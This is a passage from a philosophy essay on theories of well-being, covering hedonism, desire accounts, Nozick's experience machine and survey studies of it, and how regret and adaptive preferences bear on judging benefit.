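Crisp replies that Haydn's life may contain more enjoyment however long the oyster lives. Someone who has enjoyed both a glass of cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice* might say that she could never enjoy the lemonade as much as the novel, no matter how long the drink lasted. Heathwood finds this almost inconceivable as a claim about amounts of enjoyment. It seems to imply that hearing one line of Mark Twain could give him more enjoyment than everyone in history has had from great meals and massages. The reader more likely means that the novel matters more to her. This objection seems right, because if each hour of lemonade adds the same amount of enjoyment, the total will eventually pass any finite amount. Crisp therefore has to give up the idea that total enjoyment is a simple sum over time.

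Crisp acknowledged in 2003 that preference hedonism makes the problem worse. On that theory, stronger desires mean greater pleasures. The angel could alter the soul's desires so that, as an oyster, it would want its mild sensations very strongly, and Crisp accepted that the oyster's life could then be better.

Bramble replies to Feldman's example of Porky, who has no friends or interesting knowledge but spends many happy years in a pigsty having sex with the pigs. Bramble suggests that bodily pleasures are easy to notice but not especially pleasurable. The pleasures of love and learning build up slowly and absorb our attention, so they may be more pleasurable than we notice. Bramble also claims that an exact repetition of an earlier pleasure adds nothing in itself to the welfare in a whole life. Porky's pleasures soon become repetitive, while each new friend or novel brings a different kind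 of pleasure.

The claim about repetition is hard to believe. It implies that if Mary's morning coffee gives her exactly the same enjoyment every day, today's cup benefits her only through its effects, such as refreshing her for something new. The same claim about displeasure would be even harder to believe, since a hundredth identical migraine is surely bad for the person who has it.

Heathwood accepts that Porky may be well off, just as he accepts that a life spent counting blades of grass can go well. This reply lets him keep the sum, but some doubt remains. Gregory observes that a parent who hopes their child won't have a severe cognitive disorder hopes this for the child's sake, and not only because of how the child would feel.

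### Happiness as an emotional state

Hedonism about welfare is easily confused with a theory of happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "happiness" can mean well-being or describe a state of mind, as "depression" and "tranquillity" do. Some philosophers identify this state of mind with a balance of pleasure over displeasure, and others with satisfaction with one's life. Dan Haybron identifies it with a person's emotional state.

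In *Happiness and pleasure*, Haybron (2001) argues that many pleasures, such as eating a cheeseburger, make us no happier, and that happiness includes more than a series of experiences. It consists roughly of a person's moods, the emotions connected with them, and their current tendency to fall into particular moods. Two people laughing at the same film may be having equally pleasant evenings, but if one of them is in the middle of a depression, that person is likely to feel low again when the film ends. Haybron's account can explain why that person is unhappy even while laughing.

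However, a tendency to fall into a mood is not a feeling. If someone is prone to anxiety all week but by luck nothing sets it off, Haybron can say that they were less happy than a calmer person who felt the same. A hedonist about welfare must say that the two were equally well off that week, though the person prone to anxiety may have a worse month. Rossi (2018) proposes dropping these tendencies from Haybron's theory and counting sensory pleasures, which would bring it closer to hedonism.

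Even a correct account of happiness would only identify a state of mind. To turn it into a theory of welfare, we would have to add that this state is good for people in itself, and that nothing else is. Haybron doesn't add this. *Happiness and ethical inquiry* (2001) describes happiness as central to well-being but not sufficient for it, and *Happiness, the self and human flourishing* (2008) argues that well-being consists in fulfilling one's nature, which includes being authentically happy. Most laypeople also seem to distinguish "being happy" from "doing well", according to research by Kneer and Haybron cited in the Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025).

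A hedonist can still borrow from Haybron. Gregory describes a version of hedonism on which only feelings of happiness are good for a person and only feelings of unhappiness are bad, so the cheeseburger would be good for the eater only if it lifted their spirits. A researcher who accepted this view would ask people more about their moods than about whether they had enjoyed lunch.

### What a hedonist would measure

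Bramble defines hedonism as the view that two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains during their lives must have been equally well off. If so, a complete record of someone's pleasures and pains would, in principle, be enough to determine how well off they were. A researcher with that record would not need to know what the person had wanted, whether their beliefs were true, or how they judged their life at its end. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a simulator that could give someone a delightful but illusory life, is famous because many people think such a record would leave something out.

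The record would need a meaningful zero and a unit, since the sum depends on how far each experience is above or below neutral. For preference hedonism, Crisp suggests that zero is the point where someone doesn't care whether they have an experience or none. The unit could be one minute of an experience that the person prefers to no experience with some fixed strength. On a felt-quality theory, the researcher would instead ask how pleasant the minute was, which might give a different answer.

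Crisp expected repeated reports of how people feel to serve hedonists better than ratings of life satisfaction, because hedonists care about how enjoyable an experience is at the time. But people can be mistaken about how they feel, which is a problem even before anyone tries to add up the moments. Someone living with the whining refrigerator might report a perfectly pleasant afternoon and, on a felt-quality theory, be wrong. If Bramble is right about repetition, researchers would also have to know whether each pleasure was new.

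## Can something a person never experiences benefit or harm them?

Two men could have lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. One has colleagues who admire his work and a wife and children who love him. The other has colleagues who only pretend to admire him, a wife who has secret affairs and children who detest him, but he never finds out. Both men have the same pleasures and pains, so a hedonist has to say they are equally well off. On the desire account, the deceived man is much worse off. If both men want their colleagues' respect (strength 5), a faithful wife (8) and their children's love (9), the deceived man's total for these desires is −22, while the other man's is 22.

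Most people probably side with the desire account here, but they tend to disagree with it about a case from Parfit. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to be dying of a disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger recovered. Philosophers usually call this case the stranger on the train, though Heathwood points out that Parfit's original has no train. If Parfit's desire had a strength of 7, the simplest desire account says the recovery adds 7 to his welfare. Parfit finds this implausible, and hedonists agree, since nothing in his experience has changed.

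Hedonists appeal to the experience requirement. The case of the deceived man seems to show that this requirement is false, although the case of the stranger seems to show that something like it is true.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against the requirement comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly between choices. While inside, you would believe it was all real. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside and look after them. In Nozick's 1989 version, you plug in for life and forget that you chose to.

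Nozick thinks we would refuse, and suggests three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Nozick then imagines other machines, including one that would give us any character we liked and one that would bring about any result we could have produced in the world. He thinks we would still not want to use them, because we want to live our lives ourselves.

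Most people value reality, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, this doesn't prove that it is good for them. The experience machine argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us in itself. A hedonist can accept that people refuse the machine but explain their refusal differently.

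In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp compares two lives without asking anyone to choose between them. One woman has all the achievements of his joyless novelist, but enjoys them. Another has been connected since birth to a machine that gives her exactly the same experiences as the first woman. Crisp concedes that most of us will recoil from the claim that the two are equally well off. He attributes this reaction to our habit of valuing achievement, which usually brings enjoyment, and says the habit persists even in strange cases where achievement brings none. But people would probably react in the same way if achievement really were good for them.

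The deceived man also comes from Nozick, who asks whether we would wish such a life on our children. The man enjoys his wife's love because he thinks it is real, and he wants her love rather than the belief that he has it. Heathwood replies, as he did about the man who counts blades of grass, that a life can be high in welfare and rank low on other scales. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a similar reply to comparisons like Crisp's, suggesting that we prefer the real life because it does some good in the world. These replies seem plausible for the novelist but less so for the husband, because we feel sorry for him, and we don't usually feel sorry for people just because they have achieved little. A hedonist might answer that we feel sorry for him because we can't help imagining the day he finds out.

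Nozick denies that the machine supports the desire account, even though most people want to live in the real world and plugging in would frustrate that desire. He holds that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important, which is closer to an objective-list theory. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the common assumption that the machine poses no problem for desire theories. One difficulty is that some people want to plug in. If someone cares only about how life feels, the desire account implies that the machine would be very good for them, a verdict Nozick's readers were supposed to find unacceptable.

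### Asking people about the machine

For decades most philosophers assumed that people would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) chose reality. But many of their reasons had little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused rejected part of the scenario, for instance because they worried that the machine might break down. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing.

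De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. He asked American undergraduates to imagine that their lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and to say whether they wanted to unplug. Each version of the story went to about 24 students. Only 3 of 24 chose to unplug when their real life was in a maximum-security prison. Half preferred to stay in the machine even when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. When told only that real life would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% preferred to stay. De Brigard concluded that people are attached more to the life they already have than to reality. Status quo bias is the psychological term for an irrational preference for things as they are. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends this explanation and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

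The prison result shows very little, because someone who values reality highly could still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco result is more surprising, since neither Nozick nor a hedonist would expect half the students to turn down a life that is both real and very pleasant. But with only 24 students, the true figure could easily be twenty percentage points higher or lower. Unplugging would also mean losing everyone they knew, which the philosopher Basil Smith suggested explains part of the result. In his similar survey of a more varied sample from two countries, 71% preferred to stay plugged in.

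Weijers tried to write a version of the thought experiment in which neither option is the status quo. A stranger, Boris, has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. He must now settle permanently in one or the other. Participants had to ignore the effects on his family and say what would be best for Boris himself. Of about 80 students, 54.5% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version.

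In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks this difference of roughly 40 points into steps. Removing distractions from the story accounted for about 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past between reality and the machine for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, so the bias might explain more than the last 12 points, but even then it doesn't explain the whole difference.

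Another problem with the story about Boris is that his life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone might think that reality is good for him and still choose the machine because the extra pleasure is worth more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally enjoyable and asked 81 people recruited online to choose between them. Reality was chosen by 73 of them (90%). Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

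Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives are equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, but making the lives equally pleasant creates a deeper problem. Suppose you are 95% sure that hedonism is true, and think that if it is false, contact with reality is worth 10 points to Boris. Then choosing reality has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points and loses him no pleasure, so even a nearly convinced hedonist should choose it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem, and argues that a good test has to make people give up some pleasure for reality. This is a fair criticism, though most of Rowland's participants said they chose reality because it matters in itself, not because choosing it risked nothing.

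In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people accepted an offer of an experience machine, while 53% accepted a pill that would give equally pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill changes only how people feel, not what they perceive. Someone who takes it still has real friends and does real work, and gives up only having feelings that fit the situation. If people care about contact with reality, we would expect them to accept the pill more often than the machine, so the difference is not clear evidence that they dislike machines rather than illusions.

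In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers are better than other people at following the rules of a thought experiment, and found little difference. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored part of the story or added something to it. Some philosophers said they couldn't abandon their husbands or children, even though the question was about what would be best for themselves. Philosophers were also only slightly more consistent than the others in their answers to different versions of the thought experiment.

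Other people seem to account for much of reality's appeal. In a later survey, Weijers asked 140 American adults about a machine that would give them more enjoyable lives, including time with improved versions of the people they loved, and 42% thought it best for themselves to accept. Another 101 people read that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and 68% of them thought it best to accept. A hedonist can explain the increase, since reality would be lonely once everyone had left, but would find it harder to explain why 58% refused the original offer. The machine would have given them better company as well as more pleasure, though some of them may have doubted that it would.

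These surveys suggest that people care about both reality and pleasure. Nearly everyone chooses reality when pleasure is equal, but opinion is divided when the machine offers much more pleasure. The surveys also undermine the old assumption that refusing the machine is the only sensible response. But they can't establish that contact with reality is good for anyone, because most people could be wrong about what is good for them. Their opinions may also be inconsistent. Weijers reports that non-philosophers often confidently answer a general question about whether an event they never experience could make their lives worse, then contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs.

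The answers matter differently to a desire theorist. If Mira sincerely wants not to live in a machine, her desire is part of what would make living in one bad for her, as well as evidence that it would be.

### Which unfelt events could count

Desire theorists can try to avoid the problem of the stranger by leaving out some desires. Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life. This would also exclude Shelly Kagan's case, in which someone hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime, and it is, though no one ever finds out.

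Parfit's restriction still allows some unfelt events to count, and James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, thinks some of them should. If you cheat Griffin out of an inheritance he never expected, he is worse off even if he never learns about it. This seems right, but a hedonist can agree, because Griffin would have spent the money on things he enjoyed. To test the experience requirement, we need a case where the unfelt event doesn't affect later experience either.

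Suppose Mira's letter moves her brother to forgive her, but he dies before he can tell her. She believes for the rest of her life that he was still angry. Her wish for peace with him was surely about her own life, so on Parfit's restricted theory his forgiveness was good for her. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, uses a similar case. An author in a repressive country gives his manuscript to a friend, who smuggles it abroad and publishes it. The book is a success, but the author never hears about it. Forrester thinks the author doesn't benefit because, like Parfit in the case of the stranger's recovery, he doesn't know that his desire is satisfied.

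The judgement about the author is less certain than the one about the stranger. Many people would be glad for the author's sake that his book had found readers, but few would be glad for Parfit's sake that the stranger had recovered. Those who are glad for the author might only admire his success, as Heathwood would presumably suggest. Still, anyone who thinks the author benefits has a reason to prefer Parfit's restriction over a requirement that people know about their good fortune.

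The philosopher Xiang Yu offers another defence, which leaves the desire account unchanged but adds that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have got it. Parfit's ignorance would frustrate this second desire, and that could cancel out most of what he gains from the stranger's recovery. Forrester shows that this works only if the desire to know is very strong. In the atoms example, suppose a person wants the number to be prime with strength 10 and wants to know whether it is with strength 1. If the number is prime, the total is 10 − 1 = 9, and if it isn't, the total is −10 − 1 = −11. The person's welfare differs by 20 points because of a fact about the universe that nobody will ever discover. Making the desire to know stronger lowers both totals but leaves the difference at 20.

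Forrester adds that some creatures may have no desire to know whether their desires are satisfied. For example, a dog wants its owner to be home, and the owner is home but hiding in the bathroom. The dog probably can't want to know whether its desire is satisfied, because it has no concept of knowledge. Yet it doesn't seem any better off until it finds the owner.

### Heathwood's argument that the two accounts coincide

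If the stranger's recovery does nothing for Parfit because he is unaware of it, perhaps a desire account should include some condition about the person's state of mind. Heathwood thinks that once we add the right condition, the best desire account turns out to be the best version of hedonism. His argument has six premises:

1. A desire counts only if the person wants the thing for its own sake, and only while they want it.
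2. A desire counts as satisfied only if the person believes that they have what they want.
3. This belief is enough, even if it is false.
4. The pleasure that matters for welfare is an attitude of taking pleasure in something for its own sake, not a sensation.
5. Taking pleasure in something for its own sake just is wanting it for its own sake while believing that one has it.
6. The value of a pleasure or a believed satisfaction equals its intensity, and welfare is the sum of these values, with displeasures and believed frustrations counting as negative.

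If we grant all of these, the conclusion follows. A desire theorist who adds up believed satisfactions is then adding up the same things as a hedonist who adds up pleasures.

Heathwood supports the claim about attitudes with the example of someone who wants peace and quiet instead of pleasant sensations. If she gets it and is delighted, a sensible hedonist should count her as well off. To show that this delight consists of a desire and a belief, he points out that nobody can be pleased to have won an election without believing that they won. This is easy to explain if pleasure is partly made of belief, but it would be mysterious if pleasure were a basic attitude of its own.

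A hedonist who thinks that pleasure is a distinctive feeling will reject this analysis. A sleeping mother can want her children to be safe and believe that they are, but it would be odd to say she enjoys their safety all night. Heathwood could require her to have the desire and the belief consciously in mind, but then it is harder to deny that the pleasure is partly a matter of how this feels.

The more serious difficulty is that, on Heathwood's theory, a false belief that a desire is satisfied benefits a person as much as a true one. The stranger's case supports the claim that Parfit benefits only if he believes the stranger has recovered, but it gives us no reason to think he would benefit just as much if that belief were false. Heathwood accepts that, on his theory, the deceived husband scores +22, the same as the man whose family really loves him. He also accepts that carrying out dead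 people's burial wishes doesn't benefit them, though believing beforehand that others would carry them out was good for them.

For readers who can't accept the verdict about the husband, Heathwood suggests giving extra weight to beliefs that are true. A hedonist can make the same change by giving extra weight to pleasure taken in things that are real, so the two theories still coincide. One version of Fred Feldman's hedonism, which Pallies describes, makes such pleasures ten times as valuable. If the admired man stays at 22, the deceived man gets only 2.2. But the two lives feel the same, so the theory no longer satisfies the experience requirement. The convergence therefore shows at most that desire theorists and hedonists face the same choice about whether unfelt facts matter.

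Pallies's own view, which combines feeling and desire, gives different verdicts. On this view, the things we are disposed to take pleasure in are good for us if they really exist, so the deceived man misses several goods that the admired man has. But the stranger's recovery seems to be good for Parfit, since it would delight him. Pallies sets this objection aside because other desire-like theories face it too. One could repair the view by excluding things we want for someone else's sake, but it is unclear how much a parent who takes joy in a child's success would then still benefit from it.

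### Requiring both the fact and the knowledge of it

Forrester agrees with Heathwood that people must know about their good fortune, but insists that it must also be real, and calls what a false belief provides "ersatz well-being". If a false belief were enough, fooling yourself would often be the easiest way to improve your life. An author who wanted readers could save years of work by persuading himself that he had them.

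On Forrester's theory, a person benefits at a given time from getting something they want only if they consciously know, at that time, both that they have it and that they want it. So if your friend gets the promotion you wanted for her, but you hear about it only after a quarrel has made you stop caring, you never benefit from it. The person must also really have the thing, since nobody can know something false.

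Forrester argues that knowledge matters as well as the facts. He imagines someone who has everything he wants but believes he has none of it. This person is miserable every day, yet a desire theory that doesn't require knowledge implies that his life is going perfectly. Forrester adds that if knowledge made no difference to our welfare, we should be willing to accept a dollar to forget that all our desires were satisfied. A desire theorist could refuse the dollar on the grounds that people want to know such things, but this brings back the problem about the atoms.

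This theory gives the popular verdict in both original cases. Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery unless he hears about it while he still cares. The deceived man gains nothing from the love and respect he thinks he has, because he can't know something that isn't true. He can still benefit from a good dinner, since he wants the taste and knows he is tasting it. Forrester's conditions cover only benefit, so they leave open whether a frustrated desire harms someone who is unaware of it. If it doesn't, the deceived man's total for the three desires is 0, compared with 22 for the admired man.

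One objection to this view is that it implies Mira gains nothing from her brother's forgiveness. Another is that it requires more than a true belief. Suppose a wife loves her husband, but he is convinced of this only because a fortune-teller told him so. If his conviction doesn't amount to knowledge, the view implies that her love doesn't benefit him. Forrester accepts such conclusions, arguing that lucky beliefs are too unreliable to make someone well off. It seems more natural to say that the husband does gain something from his marriage, but that his happiness is less secure.

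Forrester's view also violates the experience requirement, despite its emphasis on awareness. If the deceived man's wife had been faithful, his life would have felt the same, but he would have benefited from her love. Her affair therefore harms him by the comparative definition of harm. The view keeps a weaker requirement, that a person must be conscious of a good thing to benefit from it. This excludes the stranger, but it doesn't imply that two lives are equally good just because they feel the same.

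### Sumner's authentic happiness

Sumner also tries to respect both cases, but he does not treat welfare as a sum of satisfied desires. In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), he identifies welfare with authentic happiness. On this theory, people are happy when they find their lives satisfying as they experience them, which involves feeling good about their lives and judging that they are going well. Their happiness is authentic if this endorsement is informed and autonomous.

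An endorsement is informed if the person isn't missing any facts that would change it. It is autonomous if it reflects the person's own values rather than manipulation or indoctrination. The autonomy condition is meant for people such as a wife who was brought up to expect very little and is content with that. Sumner doesn't want to treat her contentment as conclusive evidence that her life is going well.

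On Sumner's theory, the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, because he never experiences it. The deceived man is happy, but whether his happiness is authentic depends on how he would respond to the truth. His present endorsement of his life doesn't count if he would say that his marriage had been a sham and his life had gone badly, but it does if he would say that he had enjoyed those years and had never much cared about fidelity. Sumner can therefore explain why deception is so bad for most people without claiming it is equally bad for everyone. Nozick would object that contact with reality matters even for a man who wouldn't mind having been deceived.

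Like Forrester, Sumner has to give up the idea that two people's welfare can differ only if their experiences do. Two equally contented men may differ in welfare because one would be horrified by a fact that neither will ever learn. Sumner's theory also makes welfare depend on what a person would think after learning the truth, which is hard to pin down. The husband might say on the evening he finds out that his whole life had been worthless, and a year later he might be glad of much of it. Sumner needs a reason to trust one answer over the other. A researcher also can't find out by asking the husband without first telling him about the affair, which would end the contented life that the question was about.

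## When people get what they wanted and later regret it

People's judgments about their own lives can change even when nobody has deceived them. They get what they wanted and then stop liking it, or they come to treasure something they tried to avoid. If welfare depends on what a person wants, whether something benefited them may depend on when we ask.

There are four main patterns:

| Pattern | Example | By the earlier attitude | By the later attitude |
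|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted, obtained, later regretted | Leo gets a large tattoo at twenty and later wishes he hadn't. | Good for him | Bad for him |
| Wanted, obtained, met with indifference | A man orders a haircutting gadget after a late-night advertisement and has no interest in it when it arrives. | Good for him | Neither good nor bad |
| Unwanted, later welcomed | A man who likes being lazy joins the army reserves because his father insists, and comes to value the discipline. | Bad for him | Good for him |
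| Wanted, missed, later a relief | A woman fails to get into the band she longed to join, becomes a physicist and is glad she never went on tour. | Bad for her | Good for her |

Mira's letter belongs in the first row with Leo's tattoo, but Leo still has the tattoo when he comes to dislike it, whereas Mira's evening with the assistant had ended six weeks before she regretted it. Some theories can handle Leo's case but not hers.

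### Why people change their minds

Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that our values can change gradually or abruptly, whether because of outside forces, because of something within us, or for no particular reason. How far we should trust a later verdict depends on how and why our values changed. Mira's regret, for instance, could have several causes.

Suppose Mira's brother tells her that he recognised AI writing in the letter and nearly threw it away. She wants peace with him as much as before, but she now knows that the letter put it at risk. Her regret corrects a mistake, and she would have had the same misgivings on the first evening if she had known. Regret can correct a mistake in this way only if the new evidence is good. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines someone who goes on an expensive expedition, finds misleading evidence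 that she has made an important discovery, and is therefore glad she went.

Alternatively, Mira may have learned nothing new about the letter. When she asked for help, her wish to manage without it had a strength of only 1, but she has since come to think that a brother deserves one's own words. Calling this change maturity assumes that her new values are better and not just later. The simple desire account gives no basis for that assumption, because it ranks desires only by their strength. On that account, though, a change in values can at least satisfy a desire the person already had. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. If he spends time with a friend who strikes the balance he admires and becomes more like her, his earlier self has no reason to object.

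Mira may instead have adapted to her circumstances. If her brother never replied, she may have decided that she didn't much want peace with him anyway, so the letter was a waste of an evening. Finally, someone with an interest in the result may have influenced her. A friend who sells writing courses could persuade her that she should have written the letter herself, or the company behind the assistant could send her cheerful messages until she felt glad that she hadn't.

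When a seller has shaped a customer's verdict, the customer would have reached it whether or not the product was good. Adaptation raises a similar worry, since Mira might have talked herself out of wanting whatever she failed to get. A later verdict is good evidence of benefit only if the person would have judged differently if things had turned out worse.

Heathwood is less troubled by desires that clever marketing creates. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), he uses the example of a haircutting gadget and argues that such a desire usually vanishes when the parcel arrives, so the buyer gains nothing. If the buyer stays pleased with the gadget, Heathwood thinks it has benefited him, unless he broke his budget to buy it. He thinks it would be paternalistic to say otherwise. This is plausible for gadgets, but it implies that a marketing campaign whose influence never wears off benefits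 its victims more than one whose influence wears off in a week.

### What people know afterwards

The best reason to trust the later verdict is that by then the person knows how things turned out. At forty, Leo has lived for twenty years with the tattoo he could only imagine living with at twenty. We rely on the later verdict in the same way whenever we decide what to do by asking what we will be glad we did. Harman seems to have reasoned very well when she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a movie, realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work.

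Harman suggests that such reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you can reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer something later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge it then, you should prefer it now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs because they think you should treat a better-informed future self as an expert.

Harman then argues that the principle for desires is false. Her example is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad that he exists. By being glad, Harman means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which need not involve any happy feeling. The girl's gladness will be reasonable and won't rest on any mistake, yet she should wait until she is older. Beliefs should match the truth, which stays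 the same between now and next year, but what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, and the girl doesn't yet love this child.

We also can't estimate the size of a benefit from how warmly people endorse it, because they may be gladder about the worse choice. In another of Harman's cases, Mary has four children and is only just making ends meet. If she has a fifth, she and the other four will be considerably worse off, but she will love the new child so much that she won't be able to bear the thought of being without it. If she doesn't have a fifth, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent.

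Harman still thinks that being glad afterwards is usually a good reason to believe one chose well. The exceptions are when the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading evidence, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Few of these apply to an evening spent on a paper, and only the last might apply to Mira.

All these cases concern gladness. Harman leaves open whether regret can also mislead, so that someone reasonably regrets a choice that was better in every respect that should matter to them. She would need an example of an aversion that distorts later preferences as love does, and she doesn't find a clear one. Regret might therefore be more trustworthy than gladness.

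Pettigrew offers an example that counts against this. A cafeteria serves two menus, each with a pill that changes your tastes. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and comes with the sorbet. The second makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and comes with the ice cream. We can put invented numbers on how much you would like each dessert:

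| | Lemon sorbet | Chocolate ice cream | What you get |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pill | 8 | 9 | Sorbet, 8 |
| After the second pill | −9 | −8 | Ice cream, −8 |

If you choose the first menu, you will enjoy your dessert (8) but wish they had served you the other one (9). If you choose the second, you will dislike your dessert (−8), though you will be glad they didn't serve you the other one. The first menu is better because you enjoy what you eat. Your regret comes from the difference between 8 and 9, but the choice of menu should depend on the difference between 8 and −8.

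When Mira feels regret, she too is judging both letters by her current values, which might have been different if she had written the letter herself. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Because she will regret either choice, her regret can't show which one was worse.

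Pettigrew's conclusion that reasoning from what we will be glad of is always deeply mistaken seems too strong. Working on a paper instead of seeing a movie hardly changes anyone's values, so the comparison people make afterwards is nearly the same as the one that matters. Later judgments become unreliable mainly when the choice has changed the person making them.

### Adaptation and transformation

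People sometimes change their attitude toward something because they can't get it. The usual example is the fable of the fox who fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were sour, which gave Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* its title. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive preferences. They are a particular problem for the desire account because people can satisfy their desires by changing what they want to fit the world, as well as by changing the world.

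*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case of the second way. Neuroscientists operate on you so that you want everything that happens. Afterwards, nothing frustrates you, but you have no motive to change anything and become pitiably lethargic. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, the desire machine leaves you in the real world with all your desires satisfied, so the desire account seems to imply that it is good for you.

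According to the paper, it is hard to say what is wrong with the machine without also condemning ordinary changes in what people want. If we judge a change by the desires people had before it, almost every change is a mistake, including growing out of the desires we had at five. If we judge it by the desires people have afterwards, the easier a desire is to satisfy, the better it is to acquire, and the best desires are for what we already have. Yu describes a milder form of the problem in *Hidden Desires*. Suppose an injured runner has a desire of strength 7 to run again. Healing her leg would leave her with a satisfied desire of strength 7, and so would replacing that desire with an equally strong one to sit in her garden. The desire account seems neutral between the two.

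One proposal is to allow only changes that make a person's existing desires more coherent, which would exclude the machine. But it would also exclude many of the changes that come with growing up, since an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's. *The Desire Machine* instead gives more weight to satisfying desires for things that are more worth wanting. This gives the right answer about the machine, but it requires a standard that doesn't depend on what the person actually wants. Many desire theorists adopted their theory to avoid such a standard.

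An adapted preference isn't necessarily suspect, since the runner may find that she loves gardening. A rough test is to offer the lost option again. The fox would presumably eat the grapes if someone lowered the branch, which suggests that he never stopped wanting them. If the runner turned down a new leg, her preference for gardening would be harder to dismiss. The test fails for the desire machine, since its users would turn down every alternative.

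Deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured their deafness in infancy are a disputed case. Some people treat this preference as sour grapes, a view that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticises. Harman also thinks the preference is perfectly reasonable, because deafness has shaped these people's characters and friendships and they value who they have become. But she denies that their gladness shows that life is as good without hearing. She believes it is worse, though she admits this is controversial. Her argument about gladness doesn't depend on that belief, because people can reasonably be glad of the lives that formed them whether those lives are better or worse than the alternatives.

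L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a further difficulty. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, may be impossible to imagine until you have them, and they may also change what you value. This makes prospective parents' judgment about having children less reliable, since they don't really know what they are choosing. If they later approve of the choice, that judgment is less reliable too, because becoming parents helped shape the values they are judging by. They also still don't know what the next twenty years would have been like without children.

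Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, doubts that parenthood is impossible to imagine beforehand. She argues that even if it is, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what other people say about it. But parents may say that having children was a good decision partly because they are glad that their particular children exist, and people can be glad of that even when the decision was a bad one, as the fourteen-year-old's case shows.

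Paul and Cass Sunstein raise the same worry about public policy. Sunstein and Richard Thaler had proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if doing so makes them better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. A government that used their approval to justify the nudge would be relying on a judgment it had helped to produce.

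### Which desires belong in the sum

Richard Brandt defended the desire account in 1979, but by 1982 he had decided that changing desires were fatal to it. Heathwood illustrates the problem with a man who has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party his tastes change for good, and he wants easy listening. Suppose he wanted rock with a strength of 5 for thirty years, and will prefer easy listening with the same strength for his remaining twenty. If we multiply strength by duration and count every desire about the party, rock scores 150 and easy listening scores 100. The account then implies that we would benefit him more by playing rock, even though he no longer likes it.

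Counting only present desires doesn't work either. Someone might want to play pushpin today but want poetry from tomorrow until he dies. If he must have one of them permanently, counting only his present desire would give him pushpin, and he would be stuck with it for decades after losing interest. Brandt saw no satisfactory way to decide which desires to count. Asking what people would want if they were fully informed doesn't avoid the problem, because a fully informed person's tastes can change too.

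Parfit's work suggests counting some past desires but not others. Many desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning we want the thing only if we still want it when the time comes. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, then becoming strongly averse to it as the day approaches. His old desire was presumably conditional, so he is no worse off if he stays on the ground. Our wishes about our own funerals aren't conditional in this way, since we know we won't be there to want anything.

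The distinction between conditional and unconditional desires explains why we honour some past wishes and ignore others, but it gives stubborn people too much power over their future selves. Leo might have declared at twenty that he wanted the tattoo even if he came to hate it. That would make his desire unconditional, but it is hard to see why it would make the tattoo any better for him at forty.

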